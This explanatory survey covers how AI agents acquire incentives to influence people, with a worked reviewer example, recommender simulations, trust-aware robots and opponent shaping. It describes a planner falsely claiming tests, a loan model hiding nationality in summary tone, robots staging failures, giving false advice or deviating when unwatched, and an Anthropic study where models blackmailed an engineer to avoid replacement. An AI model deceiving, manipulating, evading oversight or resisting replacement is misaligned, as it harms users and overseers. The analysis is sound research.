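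Suppose an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed, pushing the person does not count as clearing the path, so the agent goes the long way.

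If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a one in ten chance of acting at random at each step, so that it occasionally knocked the person off the path by accident. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43 because it used the path whenever this happened. The agent responds to where the person is but has no incentive to move them. Penalising it for any change to the person's position would give it a reason to keep them where they were. The objective used here gives it no reason to do that or to help them out of the water.

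### Testing the objective on simulated users

Farquhar and colleagues then tried the method on a simulation of content recommendation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020. The simulation had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A neural network chose an article for each visitor and received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users became more interested in the topic they had just seen. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the network to influence loyalty, because they thought a service may legitimately win loyalty by being good.

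The simulation trained a population of recommenders side by side. Every 10 steps, copies of the best performers replaced the worst, which favoured any recommender whose users had become easier to predict. To apply the path-specific objective, the researchers instead calculated the selection score as if users' preferences had stayed at their starting values or had followed one of the two other baselines.

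Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

Preferences still drifted, however, even when a program chose articles at random, because the simulated users came to like anything they saw. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favourite topics, which moves their preferences faster whether or not the recommender benefits from the change. An earlier remedy moved recommenders between groups of users so that they would not benefit from changes they had caused. This reduced drift at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate in the end, and the final drift was larger.

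In this simulation, preferences are not stable, and removing the incentive prevents only part of the change. The result depends on the assumed rule for how preferences change, and the experiment included no real users. Farquhar and colleagues also could not say how much of the remaining drift was harmful because they did not know what good preferences would be, which was why they had treated preferences as delicate.

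### Holding the reviewer's confidence fixed

A designer who wants to stop the planner from lying to the reviewer could treat the reviewer's confidence as delicate. If the default is to submit at once, the planner then scores every plan with the chance of approval fixed at 0.4.

| Action | Ordinary score | Score if the default is to submit now | Score if the default is to run tests |
|---|---|---|---|
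| Submit now | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Run tests, then submit | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Falsely claim tests, then submit | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The planner now gains nothing from lying or testing, so it submits at once and gives the reviewer no new information. It scores its options the same way as a planner that treats the reviewer as fixed. Its model may include its ability to influence the reviewer, but using that influence adds nothing to its score.

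A more generous default does not help. If the default is to run tests, every action is scored with a 0.8 chance of approval, so submitting at once appears to be worth 8 when it is really worth 4. For any default, an action's score is 10 times a fixed probability minus the action's penalty, so the action with the smallest penalty always scores highest.

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. The method produced the best honest behaviour in the first, but in the second it removed useful communication along with deception. In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and an opponent wants to attack only if it is weak. The signaller earns 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent sees only whether it defends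 or retreats, and attacks if it retreats. A weak signaller therefore earns 2 by defending as if it were strong and 1 by retreating. Under a path-specific objective that ignores the effect on the opponent, retreating is worth 1 more than defending to a weak signaller, so it behaves honestly.

In the second game, the signaller sees a hidden number and the other player has to guess it from the signal. The signaller usually gains when the guess is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. All of its reward comes from influencing the other player, so if that influence is removed, every signal has the same score and the signaller learns nothing.

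Sahbane and colleagues compared this with *shielding*, in which a program checks each candidate policy against a formal definition of deception and rejects those that deceive. The shielded signaller learned the best honest policy in both games. In the reviewer example, a shield that rejected the false claim would leave tests (worth 5) ahead of immediate submission (worth 4). But the shield in these games had to check every possible situation, which is feasible only because the games are tiny. It also needed a safe policy to start from and a definition that distinguishes deceptive influence from other influence.

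A designer could instead remove a narrower path, giving the planner credit for confidence that comes from real test results but none for confidence that comes from an unsupported claim. The scores would be 4 for submitting, 5 for testing and 3 for lying, so the planner would test. But the scoring program would then have to distinguish true reports from false ones. If it could do that reliably, the designer could penalise lying directly and would have less need for a path-specific objective.

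*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead allows a system to influence people's preferences within limits. It compares how preferences would develop under the system's policy and under a baseline policy, and restricts both the total difference and the change at each step. This permits some teaching and persuasion. The choice of baseline is open to dispute, since the paper accepts that the appropriate one depends on a person's culture and stage of development. Limiting the amount of influence would not help the reviewer either, because real tests and a false claim raise the chance of approval equally, so any limit that permits one permits the other.

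### What designers have to know

To draw the diagram, designers need to know what affects what. Everitt and colleagues note that some of this follows from the system's design, since its builders know what it observes and what they reward it for. How a post changes a reader's opinions is much less certain. If the designers leave out an arrow for a real effect, the criterion can rule out an incentive that the agent has.

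The designers also have to estimate the path-specific score, which experiments often cannot provide. In the recommender simulation, a good article makes a user more loyal. A more loyal user visits and clicks more often, which should count toward the score. The user also sees more articles that change their preferences, and the effect of those changes on the score should not count. To separate the two effects, the designers need to know what would happen if the same user had the loyalty produced by the recommended article but the preferences that would have followed from the default one. They can show a user either article, but nobody can observe the same user after both outcomes.

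Farquhar and colleagues show that this problem arises in general once decisions have effects beyond a single time step. It disappears in a simulation, where the program can replay the same user with the same random events. Outside a simulation, designers have to add assumptions that they cannot fully check. A poor estimate still removes the incentive as long as it does not depend on the agent's action, but it may lead the agent to perform the task badly. Beliefs are also hard to observe, and deciding which ones to treat as delicate is partly an ethical choice.

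Side effects remain even with a correct diagram and a good estimate. A control incentive concerns only influence that raises the score, so an agent without one can still change someone's beliefs in the same direction every time. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. A recommender that aims only to interest this user would radicalise them, and cutting the path through their beliefs would not prevent it.

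### From incentives to behaviour

An agent may have a control incentive and never act on it. Suppose that approval in the reviewer example is worth 1 instead of 10. Immediate submission is then worth 0.4, the false claim −0.2 and real tests −2.2, so the planner submits at once. It still has a control incentive over the reviewer's confidence, because higher confidence would by itself raise its payoff. The definition does not count what the planner would lose by raising that confidence.

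Incentive analysis also assumes that the agent can find the action its incentives favour. Carey and colleagues present this as an advantage, because it lets them make imperfect predictions about a system without knowing how it works inside. But a weak system may never discover that a false claim would further its objective. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adds that an incentive, however carefully described, affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem.

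Some evidence suggests that changing incentives during training changes what language models learn. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a model on the immediate reward for each step, plus an approval score for how useful the step looks for the future. They prove that the model then has no control incentive over later states and rewards, and they treat the redesigned recommender as a special case. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time.

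With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its decisions changed. A model trained with their method did not do this. However, the hidden signals came back when the approval score depended on the decision that a separate, frozen model made after reading the summary. The summary could then affect the reward again through that model's decision, so training reinforced the signals.

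Even their successful version leaves an incentive to sway whoever gives the approval. Removing an incentive from training also does not guarantee that the behaviour is absent, because a model may have acquired the tendency elsewhere and may pursue an aim that its current reward does not encourage.

Researchers therefore also need to test the model directly. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests language-model agents with a benchmark that puts most of the incentives in the working environment, such as deadlines, logs and blocked official procedures, and never instructs the agent to take the shortcut. One comparison gives the agent permission to take the same action in two versions of a task, but the action helps with the task in only one version. If the agent takes the action more often when it helps, permission cannot explain the difference.

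## Trust as something a planner can raise or lower

The planner in the reviewer example has a control incentive over the reviewer's confidence, and a designer might want to remove that incentive. Robotics researchers often create such an incentive on purpose. A robot working beside a person gets more done if the person trusts it enough to let it act, so the researchers include that trust in the robot's model and let the robot plan to change it.

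### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most of this research uses the definition from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), in which trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trustworthiness here means how reliably the system does the task. Reliance is the person's behavior, such as letting a robot carry on or following advice without checking it.

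When a system's output is too hard to check, people sometimes rely on it even though they do not trust it much. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that users of decision-support software often cannot check its output before they have to decide, whereas chatbot users can look up a fact or ask again. Two people who trust a system equally may therefore rely on it to different extents.

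*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See define *misuse* as the failures that occur when people rely on automation inappropriately, and *disuse* as the failures that occur when people reject its capabilities. Too much trust makes misuse more likely, and too little makes disuse more likely. A robot may deserve trust with a plastic bottle but not a wine glass, so we have to judge calibration task by task.

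### The trust-POMDP

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) study a robot and a person working together to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or moves the object themselves.

The state has two parts. The robot can see which objects remain, but it has to infer the person's trust, *θ*, which runs from 1 to 7. This *trust-POMDP* is much simpler than an I-POMDP because one number stands in for everything the person has concluded from watching the robot. After each step, trust changes according to the outcome *e*, which records whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person stepped in, and with which object:

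*θ*′ = *k*ₑ*θ* + *c*ₑ + noise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person whose trust is *θ* before a failure has trust of 0.7*θ* + 0.6 after it, on average. A person at 6 then drops to 4.8, while a person at 2 stays at 2. Chen and colleagues also found that people who trusted the robot more lost more trust when it failed.

Trust affects the person's choice through their belief, *b*, that the robot will succeed with the object it is reaching for:

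*b* = S(*γθ* + *η*)

P(let the robot continue) = S(*b r*₊ + (1 − *b*) *r*₋)

Here *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the rewards for success and failure, *γ* and *η* are constants for each object, and S(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. Stepping in is always worth 0, so the expression inside the second S is the average gain from letting the robot continue. The last two columns below show the formula's results for two invented values of *b*.

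| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Chance the person lets it continue if *b* = 0.5 | If *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

A person who thinks the robot has an even chance of succeeding will nearly always take the glass away from it but will usually let it try a bottle. The formula is less believable for bottles at high trust, because it predicts that even a person certain of success would let the robot move a bottle only 73 per cent of the time, since so little is at stake.

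Chen and colleagues estimated the constants using data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in, and answered four questions about their trust after each object. A model that included trust predicted these choices only slightly better than one that ignored it (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), even though it had twice as many constants per object. The choices are therefore only weak evidence that trust drove what people did.

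### Moving the bottles first

Chen and colleagues then compared two robots that always succeeded. The *myopic* robot ignored trust and moved the most valuable object, the glass, first. The trust-POMDP robot moved the bottles first, when people had little reason to stop it, and left the glass until last.

In the online study of 201 people, those who worked with the trust-POMDP robot intervened 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. In the study with a real robot and 20 people, interventions fell to zero for the can and by 71 per cent for the glass. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot earned significantly more reward in both studies.

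Average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two robots. When the myopic robot moved the glass early, its success raised trust a lot, which made up for the extra interventions. The trust-POMDP robot gained by reaching for the glass after it had succeeded with other objects. A robot with a fixed rule of starting with the safest object might have done as well, but neither study included one.

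*Trust-Aware Planning*, by Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), describes a robot that earns its supervisor's trust by doing what the supervisor expects, then uses that trust to depart from those expectations. The supervisor expects the robot to follow the shortest route on a map, but the robot has a different map and knows a more efficient route. While trust is low, the robot takes the expected route. As trust rises, the supervisor watches less often, and the robot switches to the more efficient route, which an observer might have stopped it from taking.

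In each of ten rounds, 79 people chose whether to watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. The combined cost of the robot's plans and the time people spent watching was significantly lower than with a robot that always took the expected route. Trust in the last round averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for a robot that always took its own route.

This is harmless only if the robot's map is right. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume it is, but acknowledge that a robot with a faulty model could fail while nobody is watching. They suggest penalizing such failures heavily so that the planner does not build complete trust where it is unwarranted.

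### Failing on purpose

Suppose the robot drops the glass with probability 0.9. Letting it try is worth (0.1 × 3) − (0.9 × 9) = −7.8, while an intervention is worth 0, so the team does better if the person steps in. When Chen and colleagues gave the planner this problem, it had the robot reach for the glass first, because the person trusts the robot least at the start and is most likely to take over then.

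They next let the robot fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The planner now started with the can, to find out how much the person trusted the robot. The figures in the table show why the can is a useful test. Suppose high and low trust are equally likely and correspond to beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5. If the person lets the robot take the can, the probability of high trust rises from 0.5 to about 0.75, and if they step in, it falls to about 0.21. Letting the robot move a bottle would raise the probability only to about 0.53, since people usually allow that anyway.

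If the person stepped in for the can, the robot went on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person let it continue, it deliberately dropped the bottles before reaching for the glass, and by then the person was likely to intervene.

By failing with three bottles, the robot gives up a reward of at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the plan is worthwhile if it makes the person more than 0.9 ÷ 7.8, or about 12 percentage points, less likely to let the robot try the glass. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, the robot could give up as much as 3, and that likelihood might have to fall by as much as 38 points.

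Chen and colleagues found this result in simulation and did not test it on people. Over 10,000 runs of each policy, the one that maximised reward earned an average reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. The difference is statistically significant, but it shows only that the two policies differ within the model. The model's estimate of how failure affects trust does have a basis in human responses, because people in an earlier round of data collection had seen the robot fail often. But nobody observed how people respond to a robot that drops things deliberately, or what they think of it if they find out.

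### Calibration or deception

Chen and colleagues describe deliberate failure as a way to calibrate trust. The person and the robot share a reward, and anyone who knew that the robot drops nine glasses in ten would step in. Their robot arm also had no speech, so it could not warn the person instead.

But the robot in this simulation can move bottles reliably. Dropping them on purpose makes the person's trust more accurate for the glass but less accurate for the bottles. The model cannot represent this difference because it uses a single number for trust, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

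The plan also works only if the person mistakes a staged failure for a real one. The model assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them and that their trust depends mainly on its perceived ability. A person who learned that the robot had dropped the bottles on purpose would have no reason to think it clumsy, but they might well start to doubt its intentions, a kind of doubt the model leaves out. If the two had agreed beforehand that a dropped bottle was a warning about the glass, dropping one would not deceive anyone. Without such an agreement, I would call it deception, even though the person benefits.

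The planner arrives at this solution partly because its designers gave it few options. In the model, only the robot's performance changes trust, so the robot has to perform badly to lower it. *When To Seek Help* (2024) also treats trust as a hidden state in a POMDP, but its robot can ask a human supervisor for help. The estimates suggest that asking for help with complex tasks can increase trust, and the resulting policy outperformed one that ignored trust. If the table-clearing robot could ask the person to take the glass, and the person agreed, the team would avoid the expected loss of 7.8 and still earn the reward for the bottles.

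### When false advice becomes useful

How a planner treats trust also depends on what it assumes people do when their trust is low. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, compare two models of this behavior. In the *disuse* model, a person who rejects the robot's advice follows their own judgment, while in the *reverse psychology* model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

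In the simulation, a robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear, which takes time. Each site carries a penalty that combines harm and delay. If there is a threat, the penalty is 61 with the gear and 110 without it. If there is no threat, it is 50 with the gear and 6 without it. Expected trust is *G*/(*G* + *B*), where *G* and *B* measure good and bad experience. Correct advice adds 10 to *G*, and incorrect advice adds 20 to *B*. The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust.

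Suppose trust is 0.3 and the robot puts the chance of a threat at 0.9. The expected cost is 59.9 if the person wears the gear and 99.6 if they don't. Under reverse psychology, a person who distrusts the robot does the opposite of what it advises. Honest advice then leads them to wear the gear with probability 0.3, for an expected cost of about 88. Advising against the gear leads them to wear it with probability 0.7, which lowers the expected cost to about 72. But that advice will probably turn out to be wrong, which reduces trust further and makes the person more likely to do the opposite next time.

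In the simulation, the robot's advice therefore flipped when trust fell below about one half. Slightly above that level, the robot already preferred to give bad advice, because bad experiences count double and trust can fall faster than it can rise. This did not happen under the disuse model, where false advice affects only the people who follow it, so a robot that expects its own information to be better gains nothing by misleading them.

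The table shows results from 10,000 simulated missions per setting, each starting with trust at 0.33. Less negative rewards are better. The *trust bonus* is an extra reward for gaining trust.

| Robot assumes | Person actually shows | Mission reward, final trust | With a trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768, 0.22 | −833, 0.35 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809, 0.22 | −763, 0.35 |
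| Disuse | Disuse | −711, 0.48 | −713, 0.48 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878, 0.48 | −877, 0.48 |

A robot benefits from manipulating people if they really do the opposite of what it tells them. If they merely ignore it, a robot that expects them to do the opposite does worse than one that expects to be ignored, and it also loses their trust. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but they did not test whether people respond to robots this way.

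### Rewarding the robot for gaining trust

The trust bonus in the last column starts at about 30 for the first site, which makes honest advice worthwhile in most states early in the mission. It shrinks almost to nothing by the final site, where the robot still gives reversed advice because there is no future trust to protect. The bonus reduces the mission reward when the robot is right to assume reverse psychology and increases it when the person instead shows disuse, so it gives some protection against a mistaken model of the person. With a starting trust of 0.67, the bonus made almost no difference to performance.

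Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, show how to limit the task reward lost by adding such a bonus. They assign each trust state *s* a value Φ(*s*) and give the robot a bonus of *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) when trust moves from *s* to *s*′, where *γ* is the discount factor. In the discounted sum of these bonuses, the intermediate values cancel, leaving *γ*ᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(initial state) after *N* rounds. The loss in task reward is therefore at most *γ*ᴺ times the difference in expected final Φ between the policies with and without the bonus. A designer can choose Φ to keep that loss below any given limit. In simulation, a higher limit led the robot to give honest advice from more starting levels of trust.

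They also suggest rewarding the robot for moving trust towards a target level, which seems closer to calibration. But somebody has to choose the target, and in their model trust falls only when the robot performs badly. If a person trusted the robot too much, this reward would encourage it to give bad advice, much as Chen and colleagues' planner dropped the bottles.

In the 2021 simulation, the robot received the bonus when its recommendation was correct, so the bonus rewarded accuracy. Real trust can rise or hold steady for reasons other than accuracy. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how people respond after a delivery robot fails. High trust stayed high with probability 0.83 if the robot gave a detailed explanation and 0.88 if it denied the mistake, perhaps because people then blamed something else. A robot rewarded for keeping trust high would therefore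 have a reason to deny its mistakes. Denial did nothing to restore trust that was already low, while an explanation restored it with probability 0.1.

A robot rewarded for being trusted may still deceive, but in different situations. In the card game in *ToP-ToM*, by Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), a simulated robot knows whether an opponent is cheating and advises its human partner whether to challenge. A partner with little trust in the robot tends to do the opposite of what it advises. If the opponent is cheating, the robot can say "don't challenge" to provoke a challenge, but the cards are then turned over and the partner sees that the advice was wrong. If the opponent is honest, the robot can say "challenge" to prevent one, and the cards stay face down, so the partner doesn't see that the advice was wrong.

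A robot trained only on team performance successfully used reverse psychology on its partner 3,484 times when the cards would expose it and 454 times when they would not. Yu and colleagues then added a reward for trust that applied only when trust was low. Detectable uses fell to 192, but undetectable uses rose to 1,468, from about 12 per cent of the total to 88 per cent. They present this as a good balance between trust and performance, and total use did fall by more than half. However, the reward depended on whether the partner trusted the robot, and undetected deception did not reduce that trust.

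Designers can also make trust part of the task. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, required a self-driving car to visit certain junctions while keeping the driver's trust at 2 or above, and to finish with at least a 0.5 probability that trust was 6 or higher. In a driving simulator with 21 people, the planned routes met the requirements 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for the shortest routes. The requirements don't link trust to the car's ability, so a route that avoided difficult incidents could satisfy them without making the car any safer. The drivers also did not always trust the car more after watching it handle the same incident repeatedly, which is hard to fit into a model where every success has the same effect.

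### Trust in language-model assistants

Language-model assistants can explain, apologise and argue, so they can affect trust in many more ways than a silent robot arm. Recent experiments also suggest that bad performance reduces reliance on them less than the robot models predict. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned that a model had argued for a false answer in four consecutive rounds, yet many still relied on its advice. Reliance fell to a level not significantly above chance (21 per cent) only among those who were already very confident of their own answer.

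The model persuaded people 67 per cent of the time when the feedback showed that it had been helpful. A record of being helpful also made people more likely to follow fixed written hints, and the effect was not significantly larger for the model, so the model may not have built trust through conversation. The experimenters conclude that it may have succeeded simply because it had a good record and made persuasive arguments. An assistant may therefore not need to spend several rounds building trust, as the table-clearing robot did, before people follow bad advice.

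*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, gives a more hopeful account, in which users gradually learn when to trust a model by acting on its answers and seeing what happens. Both findings could be true if people learn from mistakes they can recognise but have trouble resisting a good argument when they are unsure. In that case, an assistant that makes mistakes on purpose to encourage checking would be a poor substitute for one that says which answers are doubtful.

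Even well-calibrated trust may not produce better decisions. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reviews research in which showing people a system's confidence helped calibrate their trust but did not guarantee better joint performance. It also cites work arguing that appropriate trust depends on how likely the person is to be right. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time should usually prefer their own answer to that of an assistant they correctly believe is right 80 per cent of the time. They gain most from the assistant if they can tell which of their own answers are wrong.

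## Changing another agent's incentives and what it learns

The table-clearing robot planned around trust, which is a matter of what a person expects. A planner can also change what the other agent stands to gain or lose and, if the two meet repeatedly, what it learns from experience. In the reviewer example, the planner has all three options:

- It can change what the reviewer *expects* by presenting a test report, true or false.
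- It can change what the reviewer *stands to gain or lose* by offering help with other work in return for approval, or by threatening to complain about a rejection.
- It can change what the reviewer *learns* by submitting twenty simple, sound plans first, so that the reviewer gets used to approving without reading.

A target that reasons about its choices picks the action *b* with the highest value of Σ P(*s*) *u*(*s*, *b*), where P(*s*) is the probability it gives to each state *s* and *u*(*s*, *b*) is its payoff from taking *b* in that state. Evidence and claims change P. An offer or a threat changes *u* by attaching a new consequence to one of the target's actions, without changing what the target cares about. A learning agent may never do this calculation. Instead, after each round it adjusts the parameters of its policy, *θ*, towards whatever has earned more reward. A planner that controls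 some of those rewards can therefore influence where *θ* ends up.

### Offers and threats

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewer would lose 4 units of utility through damage to their reputation if they approved a doubtful plan. The planner can offer a favour worth 6 units in return for approval, or threaten to do something that would make the reviewer lose 6 units after a rejection. If the reviewer believes with probability *p* that the planner will carry out the offer or threat, either one works when 6*p* is greater than 4, that is, when *p* is above two thirds.

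The planner has to carry out an offer when it succeeds and a threat when it fails. Suppose the planner gains 10 from approval and loses 3 if it does the favour or carries out the threat, and the reviewer gives in with probability 0.8. The offer is then worth 0.8 × (10 − 3) = 5.6 to the planner, and the threat is worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 3) = 7.4. A planner that counts only its own gains and losses therefore prefers the threat. The reviewer can refuse the offer and be no worse off, but under the threat it loses either 4 or 6.

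The threat and the promised favour also have a credibility problem. Carrying out the threat after a rejection, or doing the favour after an approval, lowers the planner's payoff by 3 and brings it no benefit. A reviewer who thinks the planner decides by comparing consequences will expect it to do neither, and will ignore both. This changes if the planner can bind itself in advance, or if the two will meet again and the planner's conduct now affects how the reviewer responds later.

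### Blackmail in a staged company

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a study of language models that had the chance to make a threat. *When AI Agents Turn Rogue* (Wolf, 2025) describes how researchers placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could read emails and send messages without asking anyone. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*, the models started with harmless business goals, then faced either a threat to their existence or a company direction that conflicted with those goals.

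Anthropic had already described a test of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4. In the passage that Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the emails implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In the wider study, the highest blackmail rate among the 16 models was 96 per cent, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

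The threat gives the engineer a new reason to cancel the replacement. It has the credibility problem described above, since exposing the affair after the replacement would not bring the old model back, but it could still work on an engineer who is unsure what a language model will do.

An obvious objection is that the scenario is contrived. The emails supply a motive and a means of pressure close together and contain little else, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may recognise where such a story usually leads. The rates therefore measure how often models made the threat in that situation, not how often the situation would arise. They also don't show whether the models were planning. A model that makes threats for their effect should stop if the engineer cannot prevent the replacement, while a model completing a familiar story might carry on. Comparing threat rates when the engineer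 can and cannot prevent the replacement would be more informative than a high rate in one version.

The objection is weaker against Anthropic's call for caution about giving models sensitive information with little human oversight. A single staged case is enough to show that a model can come up with a threat nobody suggested to it. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe the systems now in use.

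### Why naive learners end up defecting

Repeated interaction gives offers and threats some credibility. Tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma combines an offer to reward cooperation with a threat to punish defection, since a player using it repeats the other player's last move. The player doesn't have to announce the strategy, because the other can learn it from experience.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked when learning agents would arrive at such a strategy by themselves. In their version of the game, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

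Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability *p* after agent 2 cooperates and *q* after agent 2 defects. Each time agent 2 cooperates, it loses 1 point now and raises the probability that agent 1 cooperates in the next round by *p* − *q*. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, that increase is worth 2 × 0.96 × (*p* − *q*) to agent 2. Agent 2 therefore gains by cooperating only if *p* − *q* is more than about 0.52.

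A *naive learner* treats the other agent's current policy as fixed and adjusts its own parameters in the direction that raises its return. When two naive learners start by choosing at random, *p* and *q* are both near 0.5, so each loses 1 by cooperating and gets nothing in return. Both cooperate less and less until they reach mutual defection.

### Learning with the other agent's learning in view

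*Opponent shaping* means choosing actions for their effect on how another learning agent updates its behaviour. In the method of Foerster and colleagues, called LOLA, agent 1 does not try to increase *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂), its expected return given both agents' present parameters. It tries to increase

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂),

its return after agent 2 has taken one more learning step, Δ*θ*₂. Agent 1 predicts that step by assuming that agent 2 is a naive learner, which gives Δ*θ*₂ = *η*∇₂*V*₂. Here ∇₂*V*₂ is the direction in which changing agent 2's parameters most increases agent 2's return, and *η* is the size of the step. For small steps, agent 1's own update is then proportional to

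∇₁*V*₁ + *η*(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

A naive learner would use only the term ∇₁*V*₁. In the added term, ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's behaviour, and ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how agent 1's parameters alter what agent 2 learns to do.

In the example, the naive term lowers both *p* and *q* as long as agent 2 does not reciprocate, because each act of cooperation lowers agent 1's payoff. The added term pushes *p* up and *q* down, because agent 1 gains when agent 2 cooperates more, and agent 2 learns to cooperate more when the gap between *p* and *q* is wide. If *p* and *q* move as far as they can in these directions, they reach *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, which is tit-for-tat. For *p* to rise, the added term must raise it by more than the naive term lowers it, so the outcome depends partly on how large a step agent 1 expects agent 2 to take.

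Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06 per round. Pairs of naive learners did so 20.8 per cent of the time and averaged −1.98, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54. Both did better than learners in the naive pairs, but the LOLA agent gained more.

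These agents could read each other's parameters, which competitors would normally keep secret. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate the other agent's policy from its actions. They used a game in which two players collect red and blue coins, and each loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with full access to the other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for those that had to estimate the policy.

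### When both agents try to shape

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents interact. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

This mistake does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but can lead to heavy losses in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the other loses 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found that a LOLA agent tends to go straight after a single update, in effect threatening a crash so that its opponent will learn to swerve. This earned 0.94 per round against a naive learner, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 because each kept waiting for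 the other to learn to swerve.

### Shaping over many episodes

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu and colleagues removed this limit by treating the whole course of the opponent's learning as a second game, or *meta-game*, in which each step is an entire episode of the ordinary game. The state consists of both agents' current policies. The action of the shaper, the agent trying to influence the other's learning, is its policy for the next episode, and its reward is the total it receives in that episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a good strategy without a formula for how the opponent learns. The shaper will accept a poor episode now if the opponent learns something from it that increases the shaper's later rewards.

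Their shaper averaged −0.51 in the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The naive learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. The shaper played tit-for-tat until its opponent was cooperating, then alternated between plain defection and a policy close to *extortion*. An extortionate policy ties the two players' scores together so that the opponent still does best by cooperating, but most of the benefit goes to the extorter. The shaper stayed ahead because a naive learner changes its policy only a little at a time.

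Lu and colleagues trained two copies of this shaper against naive learners at first, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other shapers. The two copies ended up cooperating with each other, mostly through tit-for-tat, and averaged −1.01.

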